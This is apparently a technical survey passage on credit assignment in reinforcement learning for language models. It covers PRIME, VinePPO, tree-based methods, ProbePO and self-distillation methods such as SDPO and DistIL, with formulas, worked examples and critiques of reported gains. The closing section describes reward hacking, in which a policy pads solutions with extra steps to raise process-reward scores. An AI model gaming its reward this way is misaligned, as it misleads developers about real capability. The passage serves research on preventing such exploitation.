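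The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, whereas the corresponding result for DPO depends on an optimal policy. But the identity also guarantees less, because it shows only that the partial scores agree with the reward model's own scores for finished responses, not that those scores are accurate.

The evidence in this paper again comes from ranking solutions. The researchers trained reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used them to choose among solutions by three other models. The log-ratio models did better than the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve them further. Other methods also do without human step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from the correctness of the answer, and SPARE, which generates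 step labels using a reference solution.

### The PRIME loop

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, brought the log-ratio reward into reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, keeps training the reward model alongside the policy. It begins with three copies of the same fine-tuned model, which serve as the policy, the reward model and the reference policy. Each iteration then has six steps:

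1. The policy writes $K$ responses to each prompt in a batch ($K$ was 4 in the main experiments).
2. A program scores them. A mathematics answer gets 1 or 0, and a program gets the fraction of tests it passes.
3. A filter drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy, judging by how many of its responses were right.
4. The reward model and the reference policy process the remaining responses, which gives a reward for every token.
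5. The reward model trains on the same responses and their outcome scores.
6. The policy trains on advantages that combine the token rewards with the outcome scores, using PPO's clipped loss, which limits the size of each change.

The reward model's loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[r_o(y)\log\sigma(r_\phi(y))+(1-r_o(y))\log(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y)))\big]$$

where $r_o$ is the outcome score. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which uses a similar reward for agents, describes PRIME as limited to outcomes that are either right or wrong. The loss also accepts scores in between, however, and the programming tasks used them.

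For token $t$ of response $i$, the advantage is

$$A_t^i=\sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|}\gamma^{\,s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big]+r_o(y^i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_o(y^j)$$

Here $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is the average token reward in response $j$. (The paper's formula has the total here, but its text refers to averaged rewards, and its GRPO version divides by length.) The first half is the token's reward-to-go, computed after subtracting a baseline from each token's reward. The second half is the ordinary RLOO advantage, which is the same for every token.

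That baseline can bias the length of responses. It is subtracted once per remaining token, so its total depends on how much more the policy writes. If the other responses average −0.001 per token, writing another 500 tokens adds 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer. If their average is positive, the baseline favors short responses instead.

In the first iteration, all three models are identical, so every token reward is zero and the policy learns only from the outcomes. The token rewards become informative as the reward model learns. Reward models that the researchers updated during training became more accurate, while one that they trained beforehand and then froze became less accurate as the policy changed.

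### What PRIME gained, and from which part

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on 230,000 worked solutions, and compared PRIME with RLOO trained on outcome scores alone. After 240 steps, the average over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks had risen from 28.8% to 36.9% with RLOO and to 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME reached RLOO's final training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 with RLOO, so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time. PRIME's advantage was still 3.7% in a run of 800 steps and 4.4% in a run with 16 responses per prompt.

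With other algorithms, the gains after 240 steps were smaller. PRIME raised the average from 36.0% to 37.8% with REINFORCE, from 36.1% to 37.8% with GRPO, and from 35.8% to 39.4% with PPO. A few problems can change these averages noticeably. In the GRPO comparison, more than half of the gain came from the AIME 2024 competition, where solving two more of the 30 problems raised the score from 10.0% to 16.7%.

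Cui and colleagues interpret PRIME as potential-based shaping, with the running total $q_t$ as the potential. But the guarantee for shaping doesn't hold, because this total ends at $r_\phi(y)$, the reward model's score for the whole response, which differs between responses to the same prompt. Without discounting, and ignoring the baseline, the token rewards from position $t$ onward add up to $r_\phi(y)-q_{t-1}$. PRIME therefore adds a second, learned score for the whole response, $r_\phi(y)$, and subtracts $q_{t-1}$, which acts as a baseline that depends on the text so far.

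One of the paper's experiments separates these two parts, although the researchers present it as a comparison between reward models and value models. Each row of the table gives the multiplier for token $t$ and the average benchmark score after 240 steps.

| Multiplier | What it adds to the outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|
| $r_o(y)$ | Nothing | 36.0 |
| $r_o(y)-V(s_t)$ | An ordinary critic as baseline | 35.8 |
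| $r_o(y)-q_{t-1}$ | The running total as baseline | 36.6 |
| $r_o(y)+r_\phi(y)-q_{t-1}$ | The running total and the learned score | 37.8 |

The last two rows differ only by $r_\phi(y)$, which is the same for every token of a response. Adding it accounts for two thirds of the last row's gain over the first, and the last setup's training reward was also well above that of the other three. This suggests that much of PRIME's benefit comes from a better score for the whole response, and less from telling tokens apart. Giving every token the outcome plus $r_\phi(y)$, without the running total, would test this directly.

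A learned score could help even when a program can already check the answer, because it distinguishes among responses that the program marks the same, whether correct or wrong. It could rate a well-reasoned solution above a lucky guess if it has learned from other problems to recognize the difference. The learned score also tends to agree with the outcome, so adding it makes the updates larger, which alone could explain some of the faster learning.

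The form of the reward limits how high responses can score. For responses from the reference policy, $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ must average 1. If half of them are correct, the correct ones can average no more than $\beta\log 2$, or about 0.035, while scores for the wrong ones have no lower limit. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can't reach zero for this reason. They expect the discrepancy to be constant for each prompt, in which case the baseline would remove it.

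### What developers report

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of one of the first openly released reasoning models to rival the best closed ones. After some initial fine-tuning on example reasoning, its developers used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and keep the language consistent. A later round of reinforcement learning also aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. For problems with known answers, they rewarded responses that gave the correct answer. Cui and colleagues call this kind of reward "unhackable" because there is no learned reward model to exploit.

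Cui and colleagues give three reasons against using process reward models (PRMs) in large-scale training. First, reasoning doesn't divide naturally into steps, and even a wrong step can be useful if it rules out an approach. Second, a PRM must be updated as the policy changes, or the policy will exploit it, but fresh step labels are too expensive to collect during training. Third, a separate reward model needs its own data and training run. According to Cui and colleagues, DeepSeek reached similar conclusions and so left PRMs out of its large-scale reinforcement learning.

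PRIME addresses the objections about labels and cost fairly directly, because it uses outcomes already collected during training and starts the reward model from a copy of the policy. It scores tokens, so it doesn't need to define a step, but it also has no independent check on whether any step is sound.

Cui and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading models relied mainly on checkable outcomes and hadn't shown meaningful progress with dense rewards, citing DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5. The recipes for OLMo 3 and Magistral in the post-training survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues are also based on outcome scores. These cases show that a developer can train a strong reasoning model without step rewards, but they don't rule out that step rewards would have helped, because the recipes don't compare training with and without them. PRIME's largest test, on a model with 32 billion parameters,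 also lacks this comparison. It measured PRIME against Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the model and didn't include an outcome-only run. We also can't tell from published recipes what developers do in training runs they haven't described.

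## Can credit be measured by sampling other endings?

*Math-Shepherd* samples endings from points in a response to label data for a process reward model. The policy update can also use the success rates of such endings directly, without a learned step reward. In that case, the policy itself generates the endings, and the credit for a stretch of text is the change in success rate from its start to its end.

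In an invented example, a correct response has three segments, and the policy writes four endings from each point before the last segment.

| Point | True value | Correct endings | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before segment 1 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| After segment 1 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| After segment 2 | 0.9 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| After segment 3 | 1 | none needed | 1 |

The estimated credits are −0.25, 0.75 and 0, while the true ones are 0, 0.4 and 0.1. Both sets add up to 0.5, because an estimate that is too low lowers the credit of the segment before it and raises the credit of the segment after it by the same amount.

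If the true success rate is $p$, an estimate from $K$ independent endings has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, which is 0.25 for $p=0.5$ and $K=4$. A segment's credit is the difference between the estimates at its start and end, so its standard error is about 0.35 when the true success rate is 0.5 at both points. Halving the error takes four times as many endings.

The credits are still right on average, even with one ending per point, as long as the endings are sampled from the current policy. But too few endings can make the signal noisier than uniform credit. On a task with a pass rate of one half, the multiplier of a token with no influence on the score has a mean square of 0.25 under uniform credit. With $K$ sampled endings per point, it is $0.5/K$, or 0.5 for one ending, 0.25 for two and 0.056 for nine.

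### Replacing PPO's critic

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces PPO's critic with this method. It splits each response into reasoning steps, at line breaks for GSM8K and at both line breaks and punctuation for the harder MATH problems. The policy generates nine endings at each boundary. Every token in a step gets the change in success rate across that step as its advantage. VinePPO uses the endings only to estimate these success rates.

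On MATH, DeepSeekMath 7B reached 42.8% with PPO and 46.0% with VinePPO. VinePPO also beat GRPO and RLOO when every method trained on the same number of responses, though that number excludes the extra endings that VinePPO samples.

Sampling the endings slowed each update to 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO on the same hardware. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time. For the smaller RhoMath 1.1B, Kazemnejad and colleagues report a ninth of the updates and a third of the time, although their average update times imply about half the time. Raising the number of endings from one to three, and then to nine, improved this model's accuracy and made training faster overall.

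### How poor was the critic?

To test DeepSeekMath 7B's critic, the researchers computed reference values from 256 endings per point and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's accuracy rose to 65% during training, while estimates from nine endings were correct 70–90% of the time. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps, the critic picked the best one only slightly more often than chance for most of training. Yet its explained variance, a standard measure of a critic's quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on that measure by learning which problems are hard, even if it can't tell good steps from bad ones.

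An estimate from nine endings can't be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9. The high accuracy of these estimates therefore suggests that at most points the policy either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. This agrees with the paper's finding that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

The critic's errors grew toward the end of a response, while the sampled estimates' errors shrank. Emadi's account of fading evidence doesn't explain this, because it predicts trouble with early steps.

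The PPO and VinePPO runs differ in how they use values as well as in how they estimate them, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say that only the estimation differs. The best setting for PPO in their search was $\lambda=1$, which uses the critic's prediction only as a baseline for the final score. VinePPO instead subtracts each sampled value from the next one. A run that used the final score minus the sampled value would show how much of VinePPO's gain comes from better values alone.

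The paper's examples show both useful credit and what may be noise. In a problem about a parabola, the two steps that complete the square get 0.2 and 0.5, and the others get zero. In another response, which correctly adds 2 to a fraction, one routine step gets −0.3 and the next gets 0.4. The researchers say neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful. This pattern would appear if the estimate made between the two steps came out too low.

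### Choosing where to sample

Sampling at every step wastes endings if most steps don't change the value. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, choose the points from the policy's own probabilities. If the policy gave a token probability $p$, the token's advantage is

$$A=(1-p)\,(Q_{\text{token}}-Q_{\text{others}})$$

where $Q_{\text{token}}$ is the expected score after the token and $Q_{\text{others}}$ is the average expected score after the alternatives. With scores between 0 and 1, a token that had a probability of 0.9 can't change the value by more than 0.1. The method therefore marks every token with a probability below 0.9 and ends a segment after every five marked tokens. In one wrong solution, the model multiplies the price of a maple tree by the 600 pine trees instead of the 24 maples, and the "6" is a marked token.

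The method estimates each segment's credit from nine endings per boundary and applies it only to the marked tokens. The table shows RhoMath 1.1B's accuracy on GSM8K with and without this restriction.

| Credit | All tokens | Marked tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one advantage per response | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| Sampled endings, one advantage per segment | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Restricting GRPO's update to the marked tokens gave 7.9 of the 11 points without sampling any extra endings. Guo and colleagues suggest that this restriction directs credit to the tokens that matter and may reduce overfitting. Larger updates might also explain part of the gain, because the loss is divided by the number of marked tokens instead of all tokens, which gives each marked token more weight.

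Ending a segment after every five marked tokens worked much better than after every 100, but reducing the spacing to two helped only slightly more. On MATH, DeepSeekMath 7B did about as well with this method as with VinePPO, though this method used far fewer sampling points.

### Training on the endings too

VinePPO discards the endings it samples, but a tree method from Guo and colleagues also trains on its endings. For long responses, the policy writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways. This gives 216 responses that share much of their text. The value of a branch is the average score of the responses that contain it, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of the branches that start from the same point.

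The tree method was compared with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the tree method scored 73.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and GRPO scored 62.0%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%, so most of the gain came from reaching answers within a short limit. The runs also differed in that GRPO updated all tokens, while the tree method updated only marked ones.

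Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, start with six complete responses and branch each one at its two most uncertain tokens, with two new endings at each. This gives 30 responses for about as many generated tokens as 16 independent ones. A step's reward is

$$R(s)=\frac{[V(s)-V(\text{root})]+[V(s)-V(\text{parent})]}{\sqrt{L}}$$

where $V(s)$ is the success rate of the $L$ responses that contain the step, $V(\text{root})$ is the rate for all responses, and $V(\text{parent})$ is the rate just before the step. If four responses contain a step and three are correct, while the other two rates are 0.5, the reward is $(0.25+0.25)/2=0.25$. Dividing by $\sqrt{L}$ keeps shared text, which appears in several training responses, from counting too much. With exact values, the two bracketed terms would have the same expected effect, because they differ only in their baseline.

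Qwen2.5-14B averaged 44.5% across six mathematics and programming benchmarks when trained with TreeRL and 41.6% when trained with independent responses. TreeRL's advantage was 2.1 and 1.3 points for two other models. Hou and colleagues matched the generation budget but not the training computation. TreeRL trained on 480 responses per update and the baseline on 256, so part of the gain may come from the additional training data.

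A tree can also come from responses that GRPO has already sampled. TEMPO, the method in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), merges the openings that responses in a group share. The value at each point is the average score of the responses that pass through it. Suppose five of eight responses begin with "First" and four of those are correct, while one of the three that begin with "Let" is correct. The value rises from 0.625 to 0.8 after "First" and falls to 0.33 after "Let". TEMPO adds these changes to GRPO's signal at the tokens where responses diverge and leaves GRPO's update unchanged elsewhere. It generates no extra text, but independently sampled long responses usually diverge early, so most of their tokens would get no correction.

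### A few measurements per group

*ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) leaves GRPO's training responses as they are and measures values within them by sampling other endings. For each group of eight responses, it samples from at most five points, with eight endings at each. It picks step boundaries where the policy is very uncertain about one of the next few tokens, so some responses may get several points and others none.

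Eight endings still leave a standard error of up to 0.18, so ProbePO shrinks each estimate toward the group's mean score $\mu$:

$$\hat V=\frac{8\,\hat V_{\text{raw}}+4\mu}{12}$$

This reduces the noise by a third, but it also introduces a bias toward $\mu$. ProbePO then adjusts GRPO's advantage for each token:

$$A_t=A_{\text{GRPO}}+(a_t-\bar a)$$

Here $a_t$ is the change in value over the token's segment, divided by the group's standard deviation, and $\bar a$ is the average of $a_t$ over the response.

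Suppose a correct response has 400 tokens, and the group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives every token an advantage of 1. All eight endings sampled after token 100 are correct, which gives a shrunken value of 0.83. The value rises by 0.33 in the first segment and 0.17 in the second. The first 100 tokens get an advantage of 1.25 and the other 300 get about 0.92, and the average is still 1.

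Preserving the average doesn't preserve the expected update, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The subtracted average $\bar a$ depends on the whole response, including text after the token, so it isn't a valid baseline.

The table gives the two comparisons that include training compute, with accuracies in percent. The Qwen3 runs used Nvidia B200 GPUs and the DeepSeekMath runs used H200s.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks | GPU-hours |
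|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 75.52 | 39.08 | 89 |
| Qwen3-4B | ProbePO | 80.01 | 41.03 | 89 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | VinePPO | 43.69 | 17.31 | 944 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | ProbePO | 45.81 | 19.34 | 231 |

VinePPO sampled about 27,000 endings per update, while ProbePO sampled at most 2,560. VinePPO scored below its original 46.0%, perhaps partly because Hu and colleagues graded answers more strictly.

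In the same paper, GRPO averaged 17.62% with DeepSeekMath, slightly more than VinePPO, while the tree version of Segment Policy Optimization averaged only 15.34%. So the gains reported in earlier papers didn't carry over to this set-up, though researchers may tune other people's methods less carefully than their own. The equal-time comparison with GRPO covers only one model, and the paper mentions no repeated training runs. A separate 2026 study that matched compute disputes the benefit.

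Both the choice of positions and the shrinkage seem to matter. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 2.3 points lower when ProbePO sampled at random positions and 3.2 points lower without shrinkage. But the uncertainty score is only a rough guide, since its rank correlation with how much the next token could change the expected score was about 0.27.

### When the score comes from a reward model

All these experiments trained models on problems with checkable answers. A program can check thousands of endings with little compute. Each score is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, which Guo and colleagues give as a reason a few endings are enough. They leave RLHF to future work.

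With a reward model, scoring each ending takes another pass through a large network, and the scores have no fixed range. In an open-ended answer, one sentence may also change the final score only slightly. Suppose the scores of different endings have a standard deviation of 1 and a sentence raises the expected score by 0.1. Reducing the standard error of its credit to 0.1 takes 200 endings sampled from just before the sentence and another 200 from just after it.

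Sampled endings have one advantage over *RED* and SCAR, because the reward model scores only complete responses, not fragments or text with gaps. But they measure the reward model's expected score, including its mistakes, and more samples don't remove those mistakes. Hou and colleagues call their tree-based signals "inherently resistant to reward hacking", but that resistance depends on the exact check of the final answer.

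## Can a model that has seen the feedback supply the credit?

A group of methods from 2026 assigns credit without sampling new endings. They show the model feedback on a response it has written, such as an error message or a correct solution, and measure how its probabilities for the tokens in that response change. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation, because the same model is both teacher and student.

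### One token with and without feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. The policy $\pi$ writes a response $y$ to a question $x$, and the environment returns feedback $f$. The model then receives the question, the feedback and its original response in one prompt. It generates nothing new, but a single pass gives its probability for every possible token at each position. The credit for a candidate token $v$ at position $t$ is

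$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In the paper's example, Qwen3-8B has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n." The table uses invented probabilities for the token after "range(1, n".

| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Log-ratio | Log-ratio minus its average |
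|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.50 | −0.36 |
| ) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.08 | 3.23 |

A true advantage averages zero over the policy's own choices, but the log-ratio averages −1.15 here. That average acts only as a baseline, so training still makes "+" less likely and ")" more likely. GRPO could only have penalized the tokens in the response, whereas SDPO also gives credit to a token that the policy didn't write.

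These credits are the policy-gradient form of a loss that sums, over all positions, the KL divergence from the policy without feedback to the policy with it. That loss doesn't include the reward, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the credits are biased for maximizing expected reward.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, work out what the log-ratio measures. If the model's predictions with and without feedback both came from one consistent probability distribution $P$ over responses and feedback, Bayes' rule would give

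$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{P(f\mid x,y_{<t},v)}{P(f\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A token therefore gets credit for making the feedback easier to predict. If the feedback were only "this response is correct", a token that raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 would get a credit of $\log 1.8$, or about 0.59. Ranking candidate tokens by this credit would give the same order as ranking them by their true advantages. But when the feedback is a worked solution, a step gets credit for leading toward that particular solution, and a sound step in a different method may get negative credit. Shen, Huang and colleagues also point out that training doesn't guarantee that the two predictions are consistent.

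### A stronger teacher or the same model

On-policy distillation puts a stronger model's probabilities in the numerator of the same log-ratio. According to *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 have used this method. A stronger teacher has knowledge that the student lacks, while a self-teacher's only advantage is the extra information in its prompt. Hübotter and colleagues argue that strong teachers are often unavailable when the aim is to go beyond existing models.

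A self-teacher also changes with the policy, which can make training unstable. When the teacher always used the policy's latest parameters, SDPO reached at most 36.1% on a programming benchmark and eventually diverged. With a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher, it reached 48.8%. A slowly updated copy reached 49.3%, and another method of limiting the teacher's drift from the starting model reached 50.6%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the teacher improving.

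### How much did SDPO gain?

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the environment returns only a score. They used a correct response that the policy had written to the same question as feedback on a failed one. The table shows the best average accuracy (in percent) reached within five hours of training on the same hardware.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | Olmo 3 7B, SDPO |
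|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO's average lead is 3.3 points, but only 0.4 points without chemistry. After one hour, SDPO led by about 8 points, or by 4 over a version of GRPO that, like SDPO, updated once per batch.

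The size of the gap also depends on how well researchers tune GRPO. In Shen, Huang and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B, SDPO beat GRPO on biology by 51.8% to 29.4%, because GRPO scored far below the 59.9% in the table.

The second test used 131 contest programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, with failed tests and runtime errors as feedback. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. The researchers trained and evaluated the model on the same problems, with half of each problem's tests available during training. The result therefore measures how well the model learned those problems and is weak evidence of how well it would solve new ones.

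### Richer feedback or denser credit?

An ablation on the programming questions helps to separate the two. Hübotter and colleagues compared three ways of applying the self-teacher's credit:

- The logit-level form gives separate credit to the 100 most likely tokens at each position.
- The token-level form gives credit to only one token at each position.
- The sequence-level form averages the credits over the response and gives every token the average, as GRPO does with its score.

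Accuracy was highest with logit-level credit and lowest with sequence-level credit, but even the sequence-level version of SDPO clearly beat GRPO. That version's credit is no denser than GRPO's, so part of SDPO's gain must come from the richer feedback. One likely reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response fails, while error messages can still distinguish the failures.

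The rest of the gain came from finer credit, which locates mistakes more precisely and, in its logit-level form, provides information about tokens the policy could have written instead.

Changing the feedback had a large effect even when the credit stayed at the logit level. After 60 updates, SDPO reached 39.9% with only the environment's output, 42.6% with only a correct response from the group, and 48.3% with both. This 8.4-point range is larger than SDPO's lead over GRPO.

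Accuracy also depends on how training uses the feedback. When the researchers had the self-teacher write new responses and trained the policy to imitate the successful ones, accuracy was 42.7%, well below SDPO's, even though this method used twice as many generated responses.

SDPO also depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better with the smallest Qwen3 models. Mixing the SDPO and GRPO signals helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B.

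But the self-teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine very hard programming questions. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model. On most of the hard questions they tested, the self-teacher had never produced a correct answer before training.

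### Worked solutions as feedback

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference solutions that come with many mathematics datasets. In its method, OPSD, the teacher's prompt contains the problem and its solution, while the student's contains only the problem. With Qwen3-1.7B, OPSD outperformed GRPO after the same number of updates, although its training responses were at most 1,024 tokens long and GRPO's could reach 16,000. Within 100 updates, more than half of GRPO's batches contained no differences in reward and so gave no signal.

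OPSD had access to a full solution and GRPO only to whether the answer was right, so this comparison reflects a difference in information as well as in the form of credit.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues also found that the teacher and student differed much more on a few stylistic tokens than on mathematical ones, so the stylistic tokens dominated the training signal. They limited how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss, which made training more stable and improved the results.

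### When local credit leads to a worse policy

SDPO and OPSD compare teacher and student at each position but don't credit a token for the later differences it causes. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that training this way can settle on a worse policy.

Their example has two steps, each with actions a, b and c, and the reward is 1 if the first action is b. The teacher chooses uniformly at random, except that if its first action is a, its probabilities for a, b and c at the second step are 0.25, 0.73 and 0.02. The student starts by choosing uniformly at random at both steps. It can learn the probability of a at the first step and the probability of repeating a at the second, but it always gives b and c equal probability, so it can never match the teacher's second step after a.

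With local credit, the first step never changes. Teacher and student already agree there, so every log-ratio is zero, and the student keeps choosing b a third of the time. The full gradient also takes into account that choosing a leads to a mismatch. The smallest possible KL divergence after a is $\log 2$, so if $p$ is the probability of choosing a first, the total to minimize is

$$p\log(3p)+(1-p)\log\frac{3(1-p)}{2}+p\log 2$$

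The first two terms measure the mismatch at the first step, and the last measures the mismatch after a. The minimum is at $p=1/5$, which leaves 2/5 for b.

The proof is correct, but the higher reward depends on b being the right choice. The last row of the table shows what happens if the reward is for choosing a first instead.

| | Teacher | Local credit | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a first | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
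| Expected reward if b is right | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| Expected reward if a is right | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The teacher has no preference at the first step, so it can't show which action is right. The full gradient moves the student away from *a* only because the teacher is hard to imitate after that action. The example therefore proves that local credit can miss the later effects of a choice, but not that including those effects generally raises the reward.

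Agrawal and colleagues also show that moving toward a better teacher can lower the reward at first. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student's probabilities are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, for an average reward of 0.275, and the teacher's are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, for an average of 0.325. The log-ratio is strongly negative for the middle response, so a small, idealized update moves probability away from it, mostly to the response with zero reward, and the average reward falls. If the teacher stayed fixed and the updates continued, the student would eventually match it and reach an average reward of 0.325.

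Their method, DistIL, addresses both problems. It moves the student's probabilities directly toward the teacher's, which raises the reward in the second example starting with the first update. It also gives each token credit for how well the student matches the teacher later in the response. It measures mismatch with cross-entropy, which is high wherever the teacher's probabilities are spread over many tokens. DistIL can therefore penalize a token for leading to an open-ended passage, even if the student's probabilities there match the teacher's exactly.

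With Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1% on the four science subjects and SDPO averaged 73.0%. With Olmo 3 7B, they averaged 71.9% and 68.8%. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on 738 mathematics problems that were too hard for GRPO to learn anything from. Before this training, the model scored 50.3% on the AIME 2025 competition. Afterward, it scored 55.3% with DistIL, 51.5% with OPSD and 49.6% with SDPO.

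A version of DistIL with only local credit did worse than the full method, which supports counting later effects. But the researchers report this comparison only for materials science, where the full method did about as well as SDPO (76.2% against 75.9% with Qwen3-8B, and 76.9% against 78.1% with Olmo).

### Credit that any question would earn

A token can make the feedback easier to predict without having much to do with the question. In one of Shen, Huang and colleagues' examples, a response to a programming problem got nearly uniform credit, with the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" getting about as much as the choice of algorithm.

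Their correction, CREDIT, replaces the question in the teacher's prompt with an unrelated question $x'$ and keeps the response and feedback the same. It then subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of the resulting log-probability:

$$R_t(v)=A_t(v)-\lambda\log\pi(v\mid x',f,y_{<t})$$

Suppose two candidates for the same position, "import" and "swap", both have a log-ratio of 0.41. Given the unrelated question, the teacher assigns "import" a probability of 0.85 and "swap" a probability of 0.01. At $\lambda=0.1$, the value used in the main experiments, the credit becomes 0.43 for "import" and 0.87 for "swap". The correction gives more credit to words that fit this question but not others.

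CREDIT raised the average over science and tool use from 66.0% to 67.0% with Qwen3-8B and from 63.8% to 68.2% with Olmo. The evidence for any single task is weak because the margins of error range from about 5 to 12 points. Olmo's largest gain was on biology, from 42.0% to 54.1%, but each of those figures has a margin of over 11 points. On the programming questions, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 49.8%, and each update took about 1% longer.

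Larger values of $\lambda$ made the results worse. Shen, Huang and colleagues attribute this to a weaker training signal that makes the policy more generic. The correction also favors tokens that are unlikely for every question, such as misspellings, which may be another reason. Their illustration of cleaned-up credit subtracts the whole generic part, but training subtracts only a tenth of it, so the policy learned from a much less selective signal than the one illustrated.

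### Credit for what the student can't know

A teacher that has seen the answer may favor tokens that make sense only if the answer is already known. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the teacher has seen that the answer is 77. The teacher may give "77" a high probability right after "The answer is", even if the response contains no calculation. Training then makes the student more likely to write 77 there, which doesn't help it add other numbers.

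Li, Shi and colleagues call this privileged information leakage and report that SDPO's performance peaks early and then gradually declines. Their method, DemoPSD, trains the student toward a mixture of the two predictions:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(v)\propto\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)^{1-\alpha_t}\,\pi_{\text{student}}(v)^{\alpha_t}$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ rises with the disagreement between teacher and student. DemoPSD improved accuracy on science questions by up to 4.2% and kept the policy's choices more varied. On GPQA, a set of science questions outside the training data, DemoPSD's accuracy stayed steady while SDPO's gradually fell.

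But strong disagreement can also mean that the teacher has found a real mistake. In the Python example, with $\alpha_t=0.5$, the target probability for the correct ")" would be 0.4 instead of 0.8. DemoPSD can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only the size of the disagreement.

Other fixes bring back the outcome score. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, RLSD, in which the score determines whether to reinforce or penalize a response and the teacher sets only the size of each token's update. Another, SRPO, uses self-distillation for wrong responses and GRPO for correct ones.

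They object that SDPO ignores how hard a question is for the current policy. They multiply each question's loss by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of responses that succeed. This raised average accuracy over SDPO by 3.2 points with Qwen3-8B and by 1.8 points with Olmo. The weight is zero when every response fails. That lost little in these experiments, because the feedback came from correct responses. If the feedback were error messages, the weight would discard questions that SDPO can learn from and GRPO can't.

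## How do policies exploit dense rewards?

A policy exploits a reward when it raises the measured reward without improving what developers wanted to measure. When each step gets a score, the easiest way to do this is often to write more steps. Even if every score is accurate, extra steps can raise the reward, depending on how training combines the scores.

### Sums, means and minima

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives every sound step 0.9 and every wrong step 0.2.

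| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Four sound steps and one error | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Nine sound steps and one error | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| Nineteen sound steps and one error | 17.3 | 0.865 | 0.2 |

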